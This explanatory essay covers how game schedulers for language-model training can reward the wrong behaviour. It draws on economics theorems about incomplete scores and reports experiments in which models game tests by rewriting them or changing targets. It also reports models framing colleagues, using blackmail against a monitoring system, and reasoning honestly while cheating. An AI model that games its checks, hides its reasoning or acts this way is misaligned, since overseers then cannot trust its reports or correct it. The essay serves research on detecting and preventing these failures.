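cross-entropy of a text = −log(probability of the text).

A text with probability 1/8 has a cross-entropy of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) proposes games that use such measurements as scores. In one, the player reads a letter and writes a short text to go in front of it, and a judge model calculates the letter's cross-entropy when it follows that text. If one attempt reduces the cross-entropy from 400 bits to 250 and another reduces it only to 320, the first scores higher. With a rule against copying the letter's words, the game rewards good summaries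 without needing a human rater or an answer key.

Other games give high scores to story endings that are surprising but coherent, or to short ideas that make several unrelated documents easier to predict. Hongler and Emil want to use knowledge that a model has but cannot readily express. For example, a model may recognise a valid proof without being able to find one, and a game can reward it for learning to find such proofs.

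They acknowledge that what makes a task interesting is "intrinsically subjective" and depends on one's objective. They still exclude some tasks, such as reversing a cryptographic function, because a solution would not help with anything else. So before any scheduler runs, they have already made some judgements about which skills are worth having.

### A formula for the value of a game

Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, turn these games into a training scheme. One model plays, while another, the *meta-sampler*, writes new games for it. The scheme values a candidate game by its *transfer values*. The transfer value from game G to game H is the player's expected score on H after a round of training on G, minus its score before. A candidate's overall value is the *meta-objective*:

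O = (*qd* + *bp*) / *l*.

- *q*, for quality, measures how much training on the candidate helps with the games already played. It is the sum of those transfer values, raised to the power 1 − δ.
- *d*, for diversity, measures how much is new in the candidate. It is the gain on the candidate from practising it, divided by the total gain on it that earlier games had already produced, all raised to the power δ.
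- δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between quality and diversity.
- *b* is the gain on an external benchmark after training on the candidate.
- *p*, for pressure, sets how much the benchmark counts. It can be zero.
- *l* is the length of the candidate's code.

Dividing by length favours simple games, much as Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple environments, though far less strongly. A game twice as long needs twice the benefit to score the same, whereas one extra bit halves an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's measure. An office game with realistic tax rules would still be at a disadvantage, because those rules make it longer.

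Hongler and colleagues derive the formula from assumptions about what a sensible scheduler would do. They assume that it chooses the best next game without planning the whole sequence, and that it considers only candidates that help the earlier games and benefit from them. They also assume that *q* and *d* should be multiplied, so that a game has to do reasonably well on both. Some consistency requirements then determine the rest:

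- Merging two past training steps into one should not change a candidate's value. This means that only the sums of the transfer values can matter.
- Multiplying all of a candidate's scores by a constant should not change its value, because GRPO and similar algorithms train the model in exactly the same way. *d* therefore has to be a ratio, in which the constant cancels.
- A candidate played twice should be worth about twice as much. Playing it twice doubles both the sum in *q* and the ratio in *d*, so if *q* and *d* are powers of these quantities, the two exponents must add up to 1.

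The argument rules out many arbitrary formulas, but it applies the rule about scales only to the candidate. Once a game joins the history, its scale affects the sum in *q*, so a game with scores five times as large counts five times as much. A game that the player has trained on a hundred times also appears in the sum a hundred times. The history therefore acts as a set of weights. The formula also needs at least one earlier game to compare with, so somebody has to choose where the sequence starts.

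### What the benchmark term does

Suppose the meta-sampler offers two candidates of equal length and δ is 0.5. Candidate A helps the earlier games a lot, while candidate B helps them less but teaches something newer.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain on earlier games | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Gain from practice ÷ gain from earlier games | 1 | 4 |
| *q* × *d* | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
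| Gain on the benchmark, *b* | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Value with *p* = 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value with *p* = 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A wins when the scheduler ignores the benchmark (*p* = 0), and B wins when the pressure *p* is 10. The winner changes at a *p* of about 6.7. B would also win with *p* at zero if δ were above about 0.61.

The benchmark is a proxy for the universal score. It measures how good the player is overall, or at least how good the designers think it is. For example, the firm could use its 50 validation tasks as the benchmark. Whenever *p* is above zero, the scheduler chooses games partly to raise the benchmark, so the broad aim still influences its choices indirectly.

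With *p* at zero, the scheduler has no outside information about the aim. Hongler and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that a capable enough player and meta-sampler could still keep discovering relevant skills without limit. They define "relevant" in terms of the games themselves, requiring that performance on old games keep rising while new ones keep appearing. An assistant that kept improving at summaries and surprising stories could meet that definition and still hand over the salary file.

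### The regress of meta-objectives

Hongler and colleagues raise a more basic problem. If a scheduler needs a meta-objective to judge games, then judging the meta-objective may require a meta-meta-objective, and so on. They doubt that this kind of problem can be solved in general without an unlimited number of assumptions. Their answer is that consistency requirements determine the form of the meta-objective, so nobody has to choose it from scratch.

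This stops part of the regress, because a firm that accepts the assumptions no longer has to ask which formula to use. It still has to set δ and *p*, and choose the benchmark if *p* is above zero. The paper leaves open how δ and *p* should change during training. The consistency requirements describe how values should behave when someone merges, rescales or repeats games. They would hold equally well for a firm that wanted a bookkeeper and one that wanted a novelist, so they can't settle which aim to pursue, and the firm has to decide that separately.

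The evidence for the formula so far comes from a simulation. Hongler and colleagues do not report training a language model with it. They simulated 64 worlds, each with 256 games that drew on 64 hidden skills, and compared the formula with random choice over 2,048 steps. The formula did slightly worse than random choice when δ was zero, but with a large enough δ it did substantially better while using only a small subset of the games.

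The simulation made the task easier than real training would be. Practice at a game never lowered a skill, so negative transfer could not occur, and no game had a faulty score. Success meant doing well across the same 256 games, with no external benchmark, so the simulation could not test whether the formula leads towards an aim outside them. It also calculated every transfer value exactly. With a real model, the scheduler would have to train a copy on each candidate game and retest it on the earlier games, and Hongler and colleagues acknowledge that a good estimate may take many samples. Measuring the total gain that earlier games produced on a candidate takes little computation, because it is the current model's score on that candidate minus the original model's score.

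### Systems that write their own games

Writing games is harder for a scheduler than picking them from a list. Xu and colleagues' program made environments from programming problems that people had already written and thought worth solving. The meta-sampler starts with little more than a programming language, which has eight instructions and a blank line that clears the memory. The language ignores any other line, so every program runs, but most would presumably be pointless. Hongler and colleagues call the space of possible games enormous and leave the training of the meta-sampler to later work. They suggest trying out games on small models first.

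Training the meta-sampler would also create a new risk, because it would push the meta-sampler towards games that the formula overrates. Unlike the assistant under Schaul's meta-critic, the meta-sampler is rewarded by the same formula used to judge the games.

Suppose the meta-sampler writes such a game, in which the player has to guess a random passphrase. The player learns the phrase quickly with practice but learned almost nothing about it from earlier games, so the ratio in *d* might be 10,000. The game is useless for anything else, and its total gain on earlier games is only 0.0001. With δ at 0.5, *q* is 0.01 and *d* is 100, so the game is worth 1, more than either candidate in the table.

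With δ at 0.4, its value would fall to about 0.16, well below candidate A's 0.54. Hongler and colleagues think it implausible that a game with tiny quality or diversity could score well across a range of δ values, and this example is consistent with that. But training uses one value of δ at a time, and a gain of 0.0001 is far too small to measure reliably, so chance alone could make a worthless game look valuable.

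Hongler and colleagues also expect the formula to filter out games with faulty scores. They conjecture that a player that exploits a judge's errors will learn nothing that generalises, so such games will have little transfer value. That may be true of a trick that works in only one game. But if many games share a judge that gives higher scores to long apologies, learning to apologise at length in one game will raise the player's scores in the others, and the formula would rate these games as high quality.

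### How much the scheduler has to know

A scheduler can work without a universal score, as random choice does. PAC improves on random choice using only the games' own results. This is possible because people have already used their knowledge of the aim to choose the games. If every game on the firm's list is worth playing and has a sound score, and the games rarely conflict, the scheduler can safely concentrate on whatever the assistant is learning fastest. The worst likely outcome is some wasted practice and an assistant with uneven skills.

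The scheduler needs more information as these conditions weaken. When games conflict, it needs at least a rough estimate of their relative importance, as when deciding whether invoices or negotiation should come first. When some games may be faulty, it needs a check that does not rely on their scores. When the system writes its own games, nobody has vetted the list, so almost all of the scheduler's information about the aim has to come from its own rule for judging games.

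None of this requires a score for every reply the assistant might write. The firm could set a minimum and a maximum share for each game and use learning progress to choose the share within those limits. It could also use its validation tasks as a veto, dropping games that clearly lower the result without rewarding those that raise it. The complaints game would be dropped, and the supplier game would keep its minimum share. A veto selects less strongly for games that benefit from errors in the validation set than a large value of *p* does, because exceeding the threshold doesn't increase a game's share. The firm would still have to write tasks that reveal the harm.

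## What training does to the parts of the aim that the games miss or misscore

A set of games can harm the broad aim by leaving out something the firm wants, such as discretion with the salary file, or by including a game whose score rewards the wrong behaviour. Economists studied the first problem long before language models existed, because employers also tend to reward what they can measure.

### Paying for part of the work

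Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who gives a worker several tasks but can measure the results of only some. One of their examples is a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how much people work and how they divide their time.

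Suppose the office assistant has one unit of effort to divide between reconciling invoices (*e*₁) and dealing with colleagues (*e*₂), and its value to the firm is √*e*₁ + √*e*₂. Because of the square roots, each extra bit of effort on a task adds less value than the one before.

| Effort on invoices | Effort on colleagues | Invoice score, √*e*₁ | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
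| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the firm scores only invoices, the assistant ends up in the last row, where its score is higher than with an even split but its value to the firm is lower. A reward might also increase the total effort, but the assistant would have to put two units into invoices alone to bring the value back to 1.41. Keeping a tenth of the effort for colleagues avoids nearly two-thirds of the loss.

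The damage is worse when the unmeasured work is essential. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured work, and that the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided between tasks. For a fixed fee, the builder works for as long as the work is agreeable and divides the time as the owner wishes. Even a small bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all the effort into finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance, the best one therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

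This conclusion depends on the tasks competing for effort. In a more general version of the model, if we ignore measurement noise, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

α = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂.

- *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task.
- *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task.
- *k* is the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains.

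If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 10, the best rate is 5 when *k* is 0.5 and zero when *k* is 1. If *k* is −0.5, meaning that work on one task encourages work on the other, the best rate is 15, which is more than the measured task is worth by itself. In training, a positive *k* resembles negative transfer and a negative *k* resembles positive transfer. A firm can train hard on invoices if this also makes the assistant more careful with colleagues, but should train less on them if it makes the assistant curt. The employer in the model knows *k*, but the firm would have to estimate it for behaviour it cannot score.

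Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other responses. An employer can divide jobs by how measurable the tasks are, giving one worker the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another the rest with weaker ones. The firm could train one model hard on invoices and travel, and leave advice and confidential matters to a model with little training on games. An employer can also restrict what workers do instead of changing what it pays them. The firm could deny the assistant access to the salary file, but no such restriction would make it candid about a manager's weak plan.

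The comparison with employees is imperfect. A worker on a fixed wage may still do good work, but a model that receives the same reward for everything learns nothing from it. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to stop training and leave the assistant's behaviour as it is. A short training run, or a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, is more like a small bonus. A model also doesn't get tired, so its tasks compete only where they need different behaviour or share a limited resource, such as reply length.

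### A theorem about incomplete scores

*Incomplete contracts* are agreements that do not cover everything the parties care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems with designers of contracts, since both have to translate a goal into a structure that can guide somebody else's behaviour, and the translation has limits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how costly an incomplete score can become. Their model makes four main assumptions:

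- A person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each.
- The attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- A machine's score counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and rises with each of them.
- The machine keeps raising this score until it reaches the highest possible value, or without limit if there is none.

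Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the score.

This can be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. The second theorem shows that if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, optimizing an incomplete score will eventually push the person's utility below any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition on the world is also necessary for this guarantee. It holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each has diminishing returns that shrink towards zero relative to the resources needed to increase it further, and the resources needed never become negligible.

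Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the process with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. The states below could occur during the process if no attribute can fall below zero.

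| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| After some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value rises and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that, in their example, scoring any pair of attributes eventually led to a loss.

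Neither their paper nor Holmstrom and Milgrom's discusses game schedulers. But a schedule with fixed shares amounts to a weighted sum of the game scores. If the games measure some of the attributes and omit others, that sum is the kind of incomplete score the theorem covers. The theorem applies to any number of games. Scoring 399 out of 400 attributes still leaves one that training can sacrifice, although a longer list makes it less likely that the missing attribute is important.

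The theorem is a weaker argument against real training than it may seem. It assumes that attributes affect one another only through shared resources, which leaves little room for the positive transfer that researchers have found in experiments with games. It also assumes a fixed limit on resources, while training can make an AI model better at several things at once. And developers usually stop training long before a score reaches its maximum. The theorem is still a good reason to watch what the games omit during long training, but a firm can't use it to predict when the losses will begin.

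### Changing the score along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work under further assumptions. The first is to make the machine leave unchanged every attribute the score omits. Any increase in the score is then a real gain, provided the score values the remaining attributes as the person does. They consider this hard to implement because the list of things to leave alone is long and largely unknown. A penalty for drifting from the starting model is a crude version of the same idea, because it restrains changes in the assistant's behaviour whether or not they matter to the firm.

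The second remedy is to change the score at regular intervals. At each review, the person scores the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is how much utility a little more of an attribute adds, relative to the resources it uses. For the assistant that spends 0.9 of its effort on invoices and 0.1 on colleagues, the sensitivities are about 0.53 and 1.58, so the firm should score its conduct with colleagues next. If 0.1 of the effort moves to colleagues each week and the firm reviews the score weekly, the assistant reaches an even split after four weeks and its value rises from 1.26 to 1.41. But the remedy works only if the machine changes slowly compared with the reviews. If 0.9 of the effort moves before the first review, the assistant abandons invoices and its value falls to 1.

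It also requires the machine not to waste resources. Otherwise, the machine could destroy much of an omitted attribute for almost no gain on a scored one, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person must know which attributes matter most at each review, and the machine must not interfere with changes to its score.

The third remedy combines the other two. At each review, the score includes only the most and least sensitive attributes while everything else stays fixed. Resources then move to where they add more value, and the process approaches the best possible outcome.

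These results support a scheduler that changes its games over one with fixed shares, but the changes have to follow what the firm needs most. A scheduler such as PAC follows what the assistant is learning fastest, which may be something else. The remedies that change the score also assume that any attribute could be included in it, even if not all at once. Using many games can help when a score can include only a limited number of attributes. It does not help with discretion or candour if nobody can write a usable score for them at any stage, and the firm would then have to rely on leaving them unchanged.

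### Whether errors cancel across games

Schaul accepts games with faulty scores as long as their overall contribution is positive. One reason for thinking this safe is that errors in different games might cancel. Suppose each of *n* games judges the same habit, such as apologising at length, with an error that has a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely the errors spread around zero. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is

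(1/*n*²) × [*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*] = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*.

The first term does not depend on the number of games, so adding more games cannot remove it.

| Number of games | Variance when *r* = 0 | Variance when *r* = 0.05 | Variance when *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.088 | 0.232 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.052 | 0.202 |

With independent errors, 400 games reduce the variance to 0.0025. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance stays at about 0.20, no better than with five independent games. Errors can easily be correlated if many games use the same judge model, share code or come from the same designers. To reduce the correlation, the firm would need judges and checkers that make different mistakes, which may be harder than adding games.

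This calculation illustrates only noise, and leaves out that training selects habits the scores overrate. Independent errors offer some protection against a habit used in every game, because a habit that one game overrates will probably score lower in others. But the assistant can usually tell from the prompt which game it is playing, so it could learn one trick for invoices and another for travel, and neither would have to work in any other game.

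The tricks an assistant learns in one game might not carry over to its other work. A faulty invoice game would then mostly make the firm's invoices less accurate, and Schaul's tolerance for imperfect games would be reasonable. It would be much less reasonable if an assistant that learned to cheat at invoices became less honest in other work.

### How cheating starts in one game

People also exploit faulty scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography students answers to the state's basic skills tests to improve her own rating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small game in which a language model has a similar opportunity.

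The model receives some numbers and a target, and must reach the target by arithmetic, using each number once. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can fill in the expression honestly, or it can cheat by changing the target to something easier or rewriting the test so that it always passes. Training rewards the model mainly for passing the test. A separate check, which never affects training, compares the answer with the original problem, so the researchers can count how often the model passes without solving it.

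When Khalifa, Khan and their team trained eight ordinary models on this game, only two learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the arithmetic. The team then gave models that had not cheated preliminary training on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the game's test, as developers often do, but about 1.2% of these passed by cheating.

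This small share made a large difference to some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B barely cheated when reinforcement learning began, but their cheating rates later peaked at 80% to 90%. Their real performance also fell because cheating displaced correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, hardly cheated after the same preparation, so a faulty score does not affect every model equally.

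The examples also seem to have taught a particular method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been prepared with them, nearly always cheated by rewriting the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered cheating without examples, changed the target instead. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause. Khalifa and colleagues report that cheating learned in this game carried over to other programming tasks. This is some evidence that tricks can spread beyond the game in which they are learned, although all the tasks involved code.

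### Whether cheating spreads to other conduct

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. Few outsiders could check this, because neither the models nor their training environments are public. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), using four open models and programming problems with three deliberate loopholes.

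In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most runs. In another version, the models had instead been exposed to descriptions of the loopholes in some 70,000 synthetic documents before training. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in that version, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six tests of misconduct. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by inventing a violation by a human colleague. The table shows some of the runs with the most misconduct.

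| Model | How it learned of the loopholes | Average misconduct across six tests | Framed the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | From the prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | From the prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | From documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | From documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | From documents | 6.3% | 25% |

These rates, of which the 65% looks most alarming, varied a great deal with the model and the test. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models cheated consistently but that their wider misconduct varied. The rates also have to be compared with those of models given the same training without loopholes. In the document version, the comparison model for the smaller Olmo had itself become slightly worse, so the effect of cheating is less certain. When given both the documents and the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat,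 but its average misconduct fell.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which is connected with the AI safety group Redwood Research, provides the clearest support for a spreading effect. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. To measure wider misconduct, they combined ratings from simulated conversations with results from two office scenarios. In one, the model can frame a colleague, and in the other it can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system.

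Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Jose and Stastny also tried three changes to the training.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Repair the loopholes in the same problems | The model did not learn to cheat, and misconduct stayed low |
| State in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable | The model cheated, but misconduct stayed close to the level of models that did not cheat |
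| Train the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that present cheating as acceptable | The model cheated sooner, and misconduct was higher than with no change |

The second change, called *inoculation prompting*, included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." It seems to prevent the model from treating its cheating as part of a generally bad character. It does not stop the cheating and can make a model learn to cheat faster. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so the method may not be reliable.

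The third change failed even though the model seemed to have accepted the documents. It spoke well of cheating when questioned, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating answers. After reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct.

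Exploiting a faulty game can therefore damage conduct outside that game, but doesn't always. The experiments mostly use programming tasks with loopholes throughout, which is the main gap in this evidence for Schaul's proposal. A firm with four faulty games among 400 would also be rewarding honest work in the other 396, which might reduce or prevent the harm. The 1.2% figure from Khalifa and colleagues makes this risky to assume, but it was a share of the preliminary examples, and the reinforcement learning that followed used a game the models could always exploit.

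Large models can also try to learn how a scorer works. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be doing this.

### What it takes to notice

Schaul replies that designers can judge a game after the assistant has played it, and drop the game if it does harm. They could watch the assistant at its normal work, or make a copy of it and put the copy in test situations they choose, which he calls *copy-and-probe*. Copy-and-probe suits this problem better, because the assistant would rarely have an opportunity to frame a colleague in its normal work.

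A firm cannot detect a faulty score from that score alone. In *Countdown-Code*, the reward rose as the models abandoned the arithmetic, and only the second check revealed the change. Keeping only the answers that pass doesn't help, because answers that cheat successfully also pass. For invoices, the firm can write a second checker and keep it out of training. When Khalifa and colleagues looked for cheating in other programming tasks, they showed the models up to three tests and hid the rest, to catch solutions written only for the visible tests. The firm has no comparable check for the supplier game.

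Averages can also hide serious problems. The Olmo model that framed its colleague in 65% of trials had an average misconduct rate of 12.8%, because it misbehaved much less in the other tests. If the firm adds up gains and losses to decide whether a game is net-positive, enough correct ledgers could outweigh a fabricated accusation. The firm would do better to set separate limits for serious misconduct.

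Detecting rare misconduct requires many tests. Suppose the assistant fabricates a record in 1% of the situations where doing so would benefit it. If all 50 of the firm's validation tasks offered such a situation, they would have only a 40% chance of revealing at least one case. The firm would need about 300 tasks for a 95% chance, and tasks that gave the assistant no reason to fabricate anything would not count toward that total.

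Reading the assistant's reasoning may be quicker, but it is unreliable. Golechha and colleagues found models that reasoned as if they were solving a problem honestly and then cheated. This happened more often in runs with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, so this penalty, which limits the effects of a bad score, may also make cheating harder to notice. Interviews call for similar caution, because in Jose and Stastny's experiment with documents, the model's stated views did not predict how further training would change its behavior.

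The firm would also have to notice quickly. Jose and Stastny's training lasted only 24 steps, and nearly every model that had read the documents was cheating after 10 to 15. Once these models cheated on every attempt, the game stopped changing them, and their misconduct stayed level until the end of training. Most of the damage therefore seems to occur while the score is still rising. A scheduler that allocates rounds by learning progress would probably give the game extra rounds during that period and move on only when the score stopped rising.

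### What remains after a game is dropped

Dropping a game removes the reward for cheating in it but doesn't undo the changes that earlier rounds made to the model. Training on other games may or may not reverse them. Jose and Stastny's repaired problems show that a sound game prevents the harm when the model trains on it from the beginning, which is different from repairing a game after the model has learned to exploit it.

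Cheating can fade during training, but it can also return. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, Olmo 32B learned to cheat and then stopped, but they also report models that forgot how to cheat and later relearned it. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had seen a few dishonest examples barely cheated at first, then cheated heavily when reinforcement learning rewarded it. The firm's assistant might likewise behave well after the faulty invoice game is gone, then cheat again when a new travel game has a similar loophole.

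The safer course is to return to a copy of the assistant saved before the game began. This undoes everything the assistant learned from that game, but also what it learned from the other games in the meantime. If the firm adds a faulty game in the second week and discovers the problem in the sixth, the assistant loses four weeks of practice on every game.

If the firm tries each new game on a separate copy of the assistant, as it did with its first four games, it can delete the copy when a game turns out badly, leaving the main assistant unaffected. Schaul's suggestion to judge a game after playing it works best this way, although these trials still miss harm from combinations of games. The firm would also have to throw away any answers from the deleted copy that it had saved as training examples for its next assistant, including those that passed.
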